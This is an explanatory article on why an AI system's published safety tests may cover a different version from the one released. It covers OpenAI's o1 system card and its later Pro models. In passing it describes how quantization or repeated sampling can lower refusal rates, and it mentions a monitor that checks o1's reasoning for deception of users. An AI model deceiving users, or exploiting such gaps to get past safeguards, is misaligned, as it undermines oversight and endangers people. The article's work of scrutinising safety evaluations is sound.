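# Disclosing when an AI system's safety tests covered a different version from the one released

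## How a deployed AI system can differ from the one that was tested

Companies that build large AI systems usually test them for dangerous abilities and harmful behaviour before release, and publish the results. Customers, regulators and outside researchers use those results to judge whether a system is safe to use. But the results describe only the model and settings that were tested. The developer may have trained the model further after the tests, may give users more computing power than the testers had, or may have switched off the safeguards for the test. Most developers also keep changing a system after release. The *evaluated version* is the exact model and settings used in a safety test, and the *deployed version* is the exact model and settings that users reach at a given time. A *mismatch* is any difference between them that could change a safety result.

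An argument that a developer should disclose a mismatch between the tested and released versions is not automatically an argument that it should run the tests again. Disclosure may take one sentence in a document, whereas a new round of tests takes staff, time and computing power.

### From training to users

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model writes useful text. During training, the developer periodically saves copies of the weights, called *checkpoints* or *snapshots*. Training usually starts with a long stage on general text, followed by shorter stages that teach the model to follow instructions, reason through problems and refuse some requests. Checkpoints from different stages can behave very differently. An early one may have nearly all the finished model's knowledge but refuse almost no requests. The developer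 eventually picks a checkpoint, may train it further, and settles on one set of weights to release. Safety tests take time, so they often start before that choice is final.

In commercial use, "snapshot" also means a fixed release that customers can request by name. An *alias* is a name that the provider can point to a new snapshot. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sold one fixed release as claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 and offered the shorter claude-sonnet-4-5 as an alias for the most recent dated snapshot. However, the lack of a date in a name doesn't show that it is an alias. Names from the Claude 4.6 generation onward carry no date, but each still refers to a single fixed snapshot, according to Anthropic's *Models overview*. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, uses the undated name chat-latest as an alias. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that the company moved it to a new snapshot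 on 6 August and again on 7 October. A test result for chat-latest therefore needs a date to show which snapshot was tested.

Users of a commercial AI product never interact with the model's weights alone. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares a model to an engine, which can't move without the rest of the car. The rest of the car is the *configuration*, which is everything around the weights that affects behaviour, including the standing instructions, tools, filters and hardware.

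Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, formalize this problem. Let *i* be the public name of a system and *c* the context in which someone uses it (the time, the region and the type of account). In that context, the name leads to some configuration *s*, which includes the weights, written *r(i; c) = s*. The name is stable over a set of contexts *C* if *r(i; c)* gives the same *s* for every *c* in *C*. The statement "system *i* refuses bomb-making requests" therefore combines two claims: that testers ran some configuration and it refused, and that people who use the name *i* in the contexts *C* reach that same configuration. Even if the test was flawless, the second claim can be false, and the reader then has a true statement about a system that nobody can identify. Fixed snapshot names reduce this problem but do not eliminate it. Ristea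 and Mavroudis found that OpenAI's identifiers for its serving setup varied even under dated names, though they did not show that safety behaviour varied with them.

### What the tests measure

A *safety evaluation* is a test of whether a system could cause harm or help someone else to cause it. Developers report these tests, with their judgments of the risk, in a *system card* published at release. (A model card, the older format, covers the model alone.)

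Some of the tests measure capability, or what the system can do when someone tries hard to get the most out of it, such as breaking into a practice computer network. Others measure behaviour, or what the system tends to do, such as how often it refuses a request for malware or misleads a user. One change can affect the two kinds of result differently. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens reduces the number of harmful answers without changing the model's knowledge of biology. Extra computing time may raise a hacking score considerably but barely change the refusal rate.

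### The layers that can differ

Most obviously, the developer may keep training the model after the test, which changes its weights. A model that cannot exploit a known software flaw in October may be able to in December, after several more weeks of training on code. OpenAI, for example, ran some of the published safety tests for its reasoning model o1 on an earlier checkpoint.

Providers often quantize a model, which means storing its numbers at lower precision, for example in 4 bits each instead of 16, because the smaller version is cheaper to run. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 45 quantized versions of six small open models with their higher-precision baselines. In nine of them, text quality held steady or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points, so a developer who checked only quality would have missed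 the drop. The worst case was a one-billion-parameter Llama model, which scored about 8 points higher on text quality but refused harmful requests 68 percentage points less often.

The harm was uneven, with seven of the nine cases coming from two 4-bit methods. In the mildest compressions, at 5 bits and above, refusal rates changed by less than 3 points. Kadadekar's largest models had about seven billion parameters and AI judges did the scoring, so the figures are weak evidence of how much a large commercial model would change. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) reports a smaller effect of the same kind. One model's refusal rate for harmful medical requests fell from 37.3% to 30.7% at 4 bits, even though that model kept its accuracy better than any other in the study. Users often cannot look up the precision they are getting. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) point out in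 *Silent Updates* that the hosting company Together AI publishes the number format in which it runs OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, while its competitor Groq runs the same weights at a precision it does not disclose.

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model reads before the user's first message. An instruction to be brief might lead the model to drop a warning it would otherwise have given. The best-documented example concerns coding quality, not safety. In April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code, its programming product, to keep final answers under about 100 words, after several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how engineers later removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, in which one evaluation showed a 3% drop for two models. The company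 withdrew the instruction four days after releasing it.

**Tools.** A model that can only write text may describe an attack on a computer, but a model with access to a terminal can run the attack, read the error message and try again. How much tools add also depends on the model. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026), the same scaffold (the software that surrounds a model and directs its work) raised one model's score to the top of one of the study's scales and left another's unchanged. Testers therefore cannot measure a scaffold's effect on one model and add it to every other model's score.

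**Safety classifiers** are separate programs that screen requests or answers and block some of them. According to Abraham and Bucknall, Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, but OpenAI's own programming interface does not have that filter. The same harmful request could therefore fail on one service and succeed on the other, even though both use identical model weights.

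Large services spread requests over many servers, and some products send easy-looking questions to a smaller model. If the smaller model refuses less, a refusal rate measured on the larger one is wrong for the requests the smaller one handles. Requests can also be misrouted by accident. In August 2025, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer texts. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) puts the share at 0.8% at first and, after a routine change to load balancing, at 16% in the worst hour. The company's evaluations did not detect the decline that users were reporting. The known damage was to quality, but a safety test run only on correctly routed requests would also have missed any change in how the misrouted ones were answered.

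**Reasoning effort.** Many current models write out long private reasoning before they answer, and a setting controls how much. A model that fails a hacking exercise at a low setting may pass at a high one. Developers also change the default setting. Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default from high to medium on 4 March 2026 to shorten waits, accepting slightly lower intelligence, and reversed the decision on 7 April after complaints. Test results at high effort therefore did not describe the default product between those dates.

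### Which way the error runs

If the tested version was weaker than the released one, because it was an earlier checkpoint or had less computing power, a capability test understates the danger. People who worry about mismatches usually have this error in mind. For capability, the direction of the error is fairly predictable, since more training and more computing power mostly raise scores.

Testing a *safeguards-removed variant* causes the opposite error, overstating the risk from ordinary users of the released product. Developers sometimes train away a model's refusals or turn off its classifiers because testers can't measure its knowledge of nerve agents, for example, if it refuses every question about them. The results approximate what someone could obtain by stealing the weights or getting around the safeguards. Testing an early checkpoint without safeguards can combine both errors, since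 it is less capable than the released model but also more permissive, and nobody can tell from first principles which effect is larger.

Changes in behaviour are harder to predict than changes in capability. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports the effects of lowering the precision of the cache, the working memory in which a model keeps its processing of the text so far. At 3 bits, a DeepSeek model's refusal rate on 320 harmful requests fell from 51.9% to 32.8%, while a Llama model's rose from 65.3% to 76.6%. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) reports that earlier audits of compressed chat models also found effects in opposite directions, depending on the model and the method.

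A model's average refusal rate can stay nearly the same while its responses to individual requests change. In the cache experiment, a third model, Mixtral, refused 37.5% of the requests at full precision and 35.9% at 3 bits, but at 3 bits it answered one third of the requests it had previously refused. Calculating from the percentages gives about 40 requests that went from refusal to compliance and about 35 that went the other way. If the 40 included the most dangerous requests, the average would not show it.

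A *comparison run*, which applies the same test to the evaluated and deployed versions, can show whether they behave differently. It has to be repeated because safety verdicts on a single model also flip with the random seed, as *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* notes.

### When the mismatch arises

Some mismatches are a deliberate part of the test's design, as with the variants tested without safeguards. Retesting would not remove these mismatches, nor should it, so each figure needs a label showing which version was tested. Abraham and Bucknall describe an example in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic states there that it ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot, but some of the dangerous-capability figures are the highest values found across several internal snapshots, including variants without safeguards. Readers would be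 wrong to treat those figures as measurements of the released product.

Other mismatches already exist on release day. For example, the company may have tested one checkpoint and released another, or the product may offer a higher computing setting than the one tested. The developer knows about these differences or could easily find out when it writes the system card, so disclosing them takes very little effort. It is harder to judge whether a difference is big enough to justify new tests, and outsiders cannot do so unless they know the difference exists.

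The remaining mismatches arise later, when an update makes an accurate card outdated. OpenAI (2026) changed GPT-5.5 Instant in both ChatGPT and its programming interface on 28 May 2026 but kept the name. An update can also change how a model runs without changing its weights, as OpenAI said it did in February 2026 when it made two models about 40% faster by reworking the software that runs them. On 25 September, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, it repaired a fault that had degraded how they read images, and advised customers who use images to rerun their own evaluations. Anyone who tested during those three days whether the models would act on a harmful picture was testing versions that read images less well than the repaired ones.

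*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) argues that evidence about one version guarantees nothing about the next, even after a small change, unless the developer controls changes and retests after them. Customers of a hosted model have even less control, because the provider can replace it without telling them. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026), a study of systems that estimate a speaker's age, recommends that any claim of compliance name the exact service tested and the date, and that the deployer retest on a schedule.

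## OpenAI's o1: safety tests run on an earlier checkpoint

OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 on 5 December 2024, about three months after an early version called o1-preview. The o1 system card, a PDF that OpenAI (2024) published the same day, covered tests of behaviour and of dangerous capabilities. The behaviour tests measured, for example, how often o1 refused harmful requests, gave in to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a refusal) or made things up. OpenAI calls the capability tests preparedness evaluations.

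The preparedness evaluations mattered more for the decision to release. Under its rules at the time, OpenAI rated each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas, and could release only models rated medium or lower with safeguards in place. It rated o1 medium for persuasion and for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and low for cybersecurity and for acting autonomously. It based these ratings on tests of an earlier checkpoint than the one it released.

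### What the PDF disclosed

Before presenting any results, OpenAI wrote that exact numbers for the production model "may vary slightly" depending on system updates, final parameters, the system prompt and other factors. OpenAI (2024) had already used the same sentence in its September system card for o1-preview and a smaller model, o1-mini.

The PDF also contained more specific information, scattered across different pages. On page 13, OpenAI wrote that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, had evaluated "an earlier checkpoint of o1". On page 15, it described the model in its own preparedness evaluations as "near-final". It also said its red teamers (outside experts who try to provoke harmful behaviour) had used various snapshots between October and early December.

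A reader who put these passages together could work out that the preparedness results did not come from the released weights, but not what OpenAI had changed afterwards, how much the change mattered, or which version it had used for the refusal and jailbreak tests. Two paragraphs before the word "near-final", OpenAI wrote that it had tested throughout development, "including a final sweep before model launch", which is easy to misread as a claim that it had tested the final model.

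### Why o1 looked worse than its preview

Readers first noticed that o1 scored lower than the older o1-preview on some tests. In the hacking exercises, a model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. With 12 attempts per task, o1 solved 46% of the high-school tasks, 13% of the college tasks and 13% of the professional ones, compared with 50%, 25% and 16% for o1-preview. In a set of data-science competitions, o1-preview earned at least a bronze medal within ten attempts in 37% of cases, 13 percentage points more than o1.

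Dylan Patel, an industry analyst, wrote on social media that o1 was worse than the preview in many ways on OpenAI's own benchmarks. He guessed that OpenAI had compressed the model too far or cut its thinking time. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon replied that the company had not run some of the benchmarks on the release version. In another thread, Roon wrote that the preparedness evaluations had used an earlier checkpoint that followed instructions less well, and that the release version was "better than the preview in every meaningful way".

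The card also contained an uneven comparison that neither of them raised in these exchanges. OpenAI explained in a note in the persuasion chapter that the o1-preview results now came from that model's final checkpoint rather than the near-final one it had tested in September. The preparedness chapter therefore compared a finished o1-preview with an unfinished o1, which could have made o1 look weaker than it was.

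Someone asked why OpenAI didn't test the current version and revise the document. Roon answered that progress was so fast that the company had to write more of these cards, and that the preparedness evaluations were meant to certify that a model isn't dangerous, not to show off what it can do. But this purpose makes the choice of version more important, because a company that understates a model's abilities in a safety test may release something it should have held back, whereas understating them in an advertisement only loses it some publicity.

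### Mowshowitz's criticism

Zvi Mowshowitz wrote the longest public criticism, *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, in his newsletter. He had to rewrite his full review of the card after realizing that the scores might not describe the released model. He accused OpenAI of communicating badly, providing the wrong information and possibly failing to test the model it was releasing. He made the same complaint about o1 pro, a version of o1 that OpenAI sold alongside it.

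Mowshowitz also argued that the tests had not drawn out the full abilities of even the weaker checkpoint. OpenAI wrote that its preparedness results were a lower bound on the risk, because better prompting, more training or better tools could bring out more ability. Mowshowitz replied that deciding whether a model is safe requires an upper bound. Testing an earlier checkpoint probably makes the lower bound even lower.

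He did not claim that o1 was highly dangerous. A medium rating in more areas would not have surprised him, but a high one would have. He was more worried that the same combination of mistakes could one day lead to a medium rating for a model that deserved a high one.

On the morning of 11 December he sent OpenAI a draft and asked which parts of the card described the full o1 or o1 pro. By the afternoon of 13 December he had received no substantive reply.

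### The section OpenAI added two weeks later

The web edition of the card now has a "Scope of testing" section, where OpenAI (2024) names two checkpoints, o1-near-final-checkpoint and o1-dec5-release. According to a footnote, OpenAI added the section on 19 December 2024. The page is still dated 5 December at the top, so anyone who skips the footnotes would think the explanation had been there from the start.

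In another footnote, OpenAI says the card does not cover an improved o1 that it launched on 17 December. So by the time OpenAI named the versions it had tested, it had already launched a newer o1 that none of the published results covered.

| | PDF of 5 December | Web text with the section of 19 December |
|---|---|---|
| General caveat | Production numbers "may vary slightly" | Same wording |
| Names of the checkpoints | None | o1-near-final-checkpoint, o1-dec5-release |
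| Preparedness evaluations | A "near-final" model | o1-near-final-checkpoint |
| Outside red teaming | Various snapshots | o1-near-final-checkpoint in the new section, various snapshots in the older passage |
| Refusals, jailbreaks, false statements, bias | Version not given | o1-dec5-release |
| Tests of the model's private reasoning | Answers from o1-preview | o1-dec5-release in the new section, o1-preview in the older passage |
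| Changes after the near-final checkpoint | Not given | Better format following and instruction following, same base model |
| Reason for keeping the earlier results | None | OpenAI "determined" that they still applied |
| Later versions of o1 | Not mentioned | Improved o1 of 17 December excluded |

The new section answers most of the questions that the PDF left open, but OpenAI did not update the rest of the document to match. One test of o1's private reasoning used a second AI model to look for signs that o1 was deceiving users. According to the new section, this test was run on the released o1, but the older passage describes answers from o1-preview. That description is probably left over from the September card, because the share of flagged answers was 0.79% in that card and 0.17% in the December one.

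In another case, the new section is wrong. OpenAI used o1-preview to check whether the summaries of private reasoning shown to users contain harmful material. It openly reused that September result because the program that writes the summaries had not changed. Reusing the result for that reason is reasonable, but the check did not test o1-dec5-release.

### Errors in both directions

The new section also shows that Mowshowitz had guessed wrong about two sets of tests. He assumed the refusal tests had used the old checkpoint, and thought this explained why they showed no improvement over o1-preview. According to OpenAI's later text, those tests ran on the released model.

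This error matters because o1 did worse than o1-preview on some of the tests. On OpenAI's harder set of harmful requests, o1 gave a safe answer 92% of the time, against 93.4% for o1-preview. For requests about non-violent crime, the rate fell from 96.1% to 86.6%. A reader who relied on Mowshowitz would have dismissed that drop as the result of testing an outdated checkpoint, when it applied to the model people were using.

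He made the opposite mistake about METR, presuming that it had tested the final o1, and called its result "rather scary". Using software adapted to the model, METR had found that o1 performed about as well on a set of computer tasks as people given two hours per task. METR had in fact tested an earlier checkpoint, so the released model may have been more capable than the one that worried him.

He is partly to blame. He asked whether OpenAI couldn't even find time to say that the card was out of date, but the PDF he was reviewing included the sentence about METR's checkpoint and described the preparedness model as near-final. Still, he had spent hours on the document and had asked the company directly. Labeling each table with the checkpoint's name would have prevented both errors.

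The StrongReject jailbreak test scores how safe a model's answers remain under the most effective attacks. In the PDF, o1-preview scored 0.84 and o1 scored 0.72, which Mowshowitz called substantial backsliding. He hoped that the released model had reversed it. In the web edition, o1 still has 0.72, but o1-preview now has 0.66, with no explanation beside the new figure. This puts o1 ahead, so the apparent decline had nothing to do with an old checkpoint of o1.

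### Does the same base model justify keeping the results?

OpenAI said it did not repeat the preparedness evaluations because the changes after the near-final checkpoint were "incremental post-training improvements" in how well o1 followed formats and instructions, and the base model was the same. The *base model* is the product of the first, long stage of training, which supplies most of the factual knowledge. If later training added no knowledge of virology, for example, the model should score about the same on a virology quiz before and after it.

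This is plausible for a test of factual knowledge, but much less so for tests in which the model has to act. In OpenAI's hacking exercises, the model had up to 60 rounds of tool use per attempt. In each round it had to write a command that the software accepted, read the result and choose what to try next. A model that can correctly explain a security flaw can still fail because it writes the command in the wrong format or loses track of the task.

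OpenAI's explanation of the scores supports this objection. In the December PDF, OpenAI wrote that o1 scored below o1-preview on the hacking exercises largely because o1-preview followed instructions better. Two weeks later, it wrote that the released o1 followed instructions better than the tested checkpoint. If both statements are true, the released o1 would probably have scored higher on the hacking exercises than the card shows. Yet OpenAI gave better instruction following as its reason for treating the old results as still valid.

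Even after adapting its software to o1, METR estimated that about 70% of the failures it observed were probably spurious, including failures to use the tools correctly. Training a model to follow formats better could remove some of those failures without teaching it anything new about hacking or programming.

The September card contains a direct measurement of the gap between a near-final and a final checkpoint, though for o1-preview:

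| Hacking exercises solved | Near-final o1-preview | Final o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| High-school level | 26.7% | 43.0% |
| College level | 0% | 0% |
| Professional level | 2.5% | 7.3% |

The professional score almost tripled, and OpenAI called the overall gain a "nontrivial uplift", though elsewhere in the card it described the final model's improvements as slight. It did not say what it had changed between the two checkpoints, so the figures don't prove that better instruction following caused the gain. They show that a "near-final" model can differ greatly from the final one, and OpenAI knew this three months before it released o1.

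OpenAI's decision can fairly be defended. The final o1-preview roughly matched the version without safety training, which OpenAI had also tested in September. The near-final checkpoint was the outlier, so judging the risk by the most capable version tested would have led to the same conclusion either way. OpenAI also kept o1-preview's cybersecurity rating at low after the final checkpoint scored higher, and in December still rated it low with scores of 50%, 25% and 16%. Even if the released o1 had fully matched o1-preview's scores, OpenAI would presumably have given it the same rating.

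Testing an earlier checkpoint therefore probably did not make o1's low rating wrong. But outsiders could not judge this on release day, because OpenAI had not told them what it had changed. They also could not check how close o1 was to a medium rating, because the card does not give a score at which low becomes medium.

Telling readers about the mismatch is much easier to justify than repeating every test. Naming the checkpoints took OpenAI a few sentences. Some of the tests would have been expensive to repeat, such as the comparison in which 46 biology experts judged thousands of answers. The hacking exercises would have been easier, because there were just over a hundred tasks with 12 attempts each, and a computer can check whether the model found the hidden text. OpenAI could have repeated them on the released version and published both sets of scores, as it had done for o1-preview in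 September.

### The o3-mini card

OpenAI's next reasoning model was o3-mini. Its system card of 31 January 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) included a "Scope of testing" section from the start and listed two checkpoints, the launched o3-mini and o3-mini-near-final-checkpoint. Only the red teaming and two persuasion tests with human judges used the near-final checkpoint. OpenAI ran the hacking exercises on the launched version. It also dropped the word "slightly" from its warning that production numbers may vary.

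OpenAI also labels the tested version in the body of the card. It repeats that red teamers used the earlier variant when they compared o3-mini with older models, and that a public jailbreaking contest that opened on 4 January used it too. Readers no longer have to combine remarks from different chapters to find out which version produced a result.

OpenAI's statement that all the other evaluations were "on the final model" is imprecise, because seven biologists spent a week with a variant that had its safeguards removed. OpenAI explains the difference elsewhere in the system card.

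OpenAI also warned that the card's scores for older models came from their latest versions and might differ from those it had published at launch. In one test, the model acts as a maths tutor and must keep the answer from a student who tries to trick it. When that instruction came from the system message, GPT-4o, OpenAI's main general-purpose model, scored 0.33 in the o1 card and 0.62 in the o3-mini card. In the meantime, OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to give system message instructions priority over the user's, but the model was listed as GPT-4o in both cards.

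For the tests that it did carry over, OpenAI again pointed out that the base model was the same. That is a weak reason for not repeating red teaming, which mostly tests whether a model can be made to give harmful answers. The result depends heavily on the later training, which OpenAI had changed. The cost of bringing the human testers back is a better reason. OpenAI also had some evidence about the launched version from its own jailbreak tests, on which o3-mini scored about the same as o1-mini. It did not publish a comparison of the two o3-mini checkpoints, so readers know which version the red teamers attacked but not how differently the launched one would have responded.

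## OpenAI's Pro models: released with more computing than the tested setting

OpenAI released o1 with different weights from the ones it had used in its preparedness tests. According to OpenAI, its Pro models use the same underlying model as the ordinary version but spend much more computing on each question. OpenAI has published most of its safety results for the ordinary setting and treated them as evidence about Pro.

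### Several attempts at one question

Extra computing can go into longer reasoning or into *parallel test-time computing*, which means making several attempts at the same question at once and then choosing one answer or combining them. ("Test time" is the field's term for any moment when a trained model is in use. It has nothing to do with safety tests.)

Suppose a model gets a hard problem right in 30% of its attempts. If it makes eight independent attempts, the chance that all of them fail is 0.7^8, or about 6%. A system with a perfect selector, which always recognizes a correct answer when there is one, would therefore solve the problem about 94% of the time. For a success rate *p* and *k* independent attempts, the system's chance of solving the problem is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

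Real gains are smaller, partly because attempts by the same model tend to fail for the same reason. If the model scores 30% because it always gets the same 30% of questions right and the rest wrong, eight attempts also score 30%. Selection errors reduce the gains further. A selector that finds the correct answer only 70% of the time when there is one would lower the 94% to 66%. Selection is nearly perfect in hacking exercises, where the hidden text is either right or wrong, but it is harder for laboratory protocols, because it takes an expert or an experiment to tell whether one works.

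*Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) gives one measurement of the gain. The highest Pro mode of GPT-5.5 scored 63.09%, about 4 percentage points more than the lightest ordinary mode, and took about 6.8 times as long to answer. It scored 3.3 points more than the heaviest ordinary mode, but the confidence intervals overlapped. Gains on other kinds of task could be much larger or smaller.

### o3-pro and GPT-5

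OpenAI released o3-pro in June 2025 without a separate system card. It said that o3-pro used the same underlying model as o3 and referred readers to o3's card for safety details. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, objected that the term "system card" exists because the model isn't the only thing that matters. He wrote that if OpenAI had skipped a full assessment because it expected similar results and had other launches to prepare, it should have said so. Mowshowitz wanted the charts to include o3-pro's own scores, since they presumably differed from o3's.

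OpenAI gave a fuller explanation two months later, in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). It described gpt-5-thinking-pro as gpt-5-thinking run with parallel test-time computing. OpenAI said it had not rerun the safety evaluations on Pro because it considered the gpt-5-thinking results "strong proxies". This answers Brundage's complaint about disclosure but doesn't give Mowshowitz the scores he wanted.

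OpenAI made an exception for biology and also ran those evaluations on Pro, because gpt-5-thinking was near the High threshold. It acknowledged that parallel computing can raise scores on some evaluations. High means that a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that gpt-5-thinking could do this, but as a precaution it was already treating the model as High in biological and chemical capability in both settings.

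OpenAI plotted those scores in charts, but its written commentary does not compare the two settings. In that commentary, OpenAI reports that no tested model beat the 80% scored by a consensus of experts on a multiple-choice test of tacit laboratory knowledge. On open-ended questions about faulty lab protocols, every model scored below the median expert's 42%. If Pro was among the models compared in both tests, the extra computing did not raise its score above the experts' in either one.

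The exception suggests a sensible rule that results from the ordinary setting are good enough for Pro only when they are far below a threshold. OpenAI did not say how far below they must be, so an outsider can't apply the rule to its other tests.

In the same card, OpenAI disclosed a mismatch in the opposite direction. It ran all the preparedness evaluations at the highest verbosity (how much the model writes) it had trained into the model, which was higher than any setting then available to developers. This is a cautious choice for a capability test. OpenAI added that verbosity can change the scores.

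### The complaint about GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) names only the Thinking version in its title and introduction, whereas OpenAI had introduced the Pro setting at the start of the GPT-5 card.

Later that month, two researchers complained publicly that OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 Pro without publishing any safety tests of it. They used OpenAI's benchmark scores to argue that it was probably the best system in the world for several kinds of work that could be misused, including biology research and hacking. They couldn't know what OpenAI had tested privately, but said they would bet significant money that it had not run tests as thorough as those for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

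They had noticed the problem by accident. While preparing a safety evaluation of another company's model, they spent $6,000 running LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks, on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking. Pro did noticeably better. On questions about scientific figures, it scored 78.3% without tools, comparable to the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with tools. They looked for published safety results to compare with theirs and found none for GPT-5.2 Pro either. OpenAI had released it on 11 December 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February 2026. Their median guess was that for about two months the strongest available system for dual-use biology had no published safety tests.

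This is good evidence that the Pro setting can change an important score, but weak evidence of danger, because reading figures well falls far short of helping someone make a weapon. The researchers thought it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI runs classifiers that block dangerous requests.

Readers soon pointed them to OpenAI's earlier statements about o3-pro and GPT-5, and they corrected their post to say that the problem went back at least to o3-pro, that others had raised it before, and that Pro was probably the Thinking model with additional software around it. One reader found the original wording confusing because GPT-5.4 did have a system card, but it did not cover Pro.

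Their main recommendation was still that a team of one to three people at an existing organization test such systems soon after release. They pointed to the GPT-5 card's exception for biology, where OpenAI had thought Pro worth testing. Outsiders could not check whether GPT-5.4 Pro warranted the same testing or whether OpenAI had tested it internally.

The correction removes the suggestion that GPT-5.4 Pro was an entirely new and unexamined model. The complaint about disclosure still holds, because a reader of the GPT-5.4 card's introduction would have had to remember a sentence from another model's card, published seven months earlier, and guess that OpenAI still reasoned the same way.

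It is less clear whether OpenAI should have run the tests again. OpenAI already treated GPT-5.4 Thinking as High in biology and cybersecurity and applied the matching safeguards. A better score from Pro would have changed the rating in those areas only if it reached Critical, the next level up. A better score could have mattered more for AI self-improvement, where OpenAI rated the model below High.

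### Does a safe model stay safe with more computing?

One person replied to the complaint with what they took to be OpenAI's reasoning. Anyone who can use the ordinary model can ask it the same question many times and have another model choose the best answer. A safety assessment of the ordinary model therefore has to cover whatever users might build around it, including software written with bad intentions. If the model passes, the scaffold OpenAI builds around it must be safe too.

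A home-made version would differ from Pro because OpenAI does not show customers the model's raw reasoning, which a selector could use to judge the attempts. The same reply suggested asking the model to include a summary of its reasoning in each answer. Outsiders could then compare this imitation with the ordinary setting to estimate roughly how much parallel computing adds.

The argument is valid only if the tests of the ordinary model cover such scaffolds. OpenAI calls its capability results for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 a lower bound, as it did for o1, and lists different scaffolding among the things that could raise them. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that a passing result applies to any scaffold. Pro also makes the extra ability available to people who could not build the software themselves, which matters for a threshold defined by how much a model helps novices.

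Still, some of OpenAI's tests already allow for repeated attempts. In the hacking exercises for GPT-5, OpenAI recorded the chance that at least one of 12 attempts would succeed. This score assumes the best attempt is always chosen, so if Pro makes 12 attempts or fewer, the ordinary model's score is probably a generous estimate of what a single Pro answer could achieve. On tests that score single attempts, the ordinary model's result could be well below Pro's.

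The number of attempts can also determine whether a test detects an ability. ChatGPT agent, an earlier OpenAI product, had failed a simulated network attack in all 16 of its original trials. When OpenAI gave it 30 trials for the GPT-5 system card, it succeeded once. OpenAI attributed the change to the larger number of trials.

### What OpenAI tested on GPT-5.5 Pro

OpenAI was more careful with its next Pro release. The *GPT-5.5 System Card*, published on 23 April 2026, says that OpenAI "generally" treats the results for GPT-5.5 as strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses the same model with parallel computing. OpenAI tested Pro separately where it judged that this setting could materially affect the risks or the safeguards needed. The card does not say how many attempts Pro makes or how it turns them into one answer.

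| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit laboratory knowledge (expert consensus: 80%) | Below 80% | 81.67% |
| Biochemistry knowledge (GPT-5.4 Thinking: 30.97%) | 32.32% | 39.26% |
| Professional hacking exercises | Too close to the maximum to be informative | Not run |
| Exploiting flaws in web applications | Slightly above earlier models | Slightly above earlier models |
| Attacks on simulated networks | 14 of 15 scenarios | No result given |
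| Disallowed requests | Scores for nine categories | No result given |

On the test of tacit knowledge, Pro beat the expert score, while the ordinary setting fell short of it. OpenAI left the Pro result out of the chart and reported it in one sentence underneath, marked "not pictured". OpenAI scored the test in two ways, one of which counts refusals as correct answers, and it does not clearly state which one produced the Pro figure. Pro's margin was 1.67 points, so the scoring method could determine whether it beat the expert score.

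The biochemistry test was meant to catch a sudden jump between models, and OpenAI had decided in advance to investigate further if the increase reached 30%. Its text discusses only GPT-5.5's ordinary setting, which improved on GPT-5.4 Thinking by 1.35 percentage points. GPT-5.5 Pro improved by 8.29 points, about six times as much, but that result appears only in the table. OpenAI evidently counts the 30% in percentage points, so Pro was far below the threshold. As a proportion of the older model's score, however, the increase was about 27%. The comparison also sets GPT-5.5 Pro against the ordinary setting of GPT-5.4. Without scores for GPT-5.4 Pro, readers can't separate the effect of the new model from the effect of the extra computing.

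Neither result changed OpenAI's classification of the model, which it was already treating as High in biology. But the results show that the ordinary setting is an imperfect proxy for the Pro setting in the area OpenAI thought worth checking.

OpenAI skipped the hacking exercises for Pro because GPT-5.5 had already saturated them. That is a good reason not to spend money on them, since Pro could hardly have scored higher, but Pro could still be better at hacking. To assess whether GPT-5.5 reached Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI used a harder test. It gave the model large amounts of computing and software that could pursue many lines of investigation in parallel for days, and set it to attack widely used, well-defended programs. The model found promising flaws but did not produce a complete working attack. Although this did not test the Pro product itself, it is much better evidence about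 the effect of extra computing than a short exercise run at the ordinary setting.

More computing would probably have improved GPT-5.5's results further. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, allowed the model up to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt on its simulated networks. OpenAI reported that performance was still improving at that limit.

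In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz said it was usually fine to test Pro separately only where the difference mattered, and that he would point out the cases that made him suspicious.

### How extra attempts can change behaviour

Comparing Pro with the ordinary setting is harder for behaviour than for capability, because the result depends on how the selector chooses among answers. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 95% of the time. Across eight independent attempts, there is about a 34% chance that at least one complies. If the selector favours the most detailed answer, it could pass on the harmful one, and the refusal rate could fall to 66%. Harmful answers would be extremely rare if it favoured refusals instead. The weights are the same in both cases, so a reader can't work out from the ordinary model's refusal rate which case Pro is closer to.

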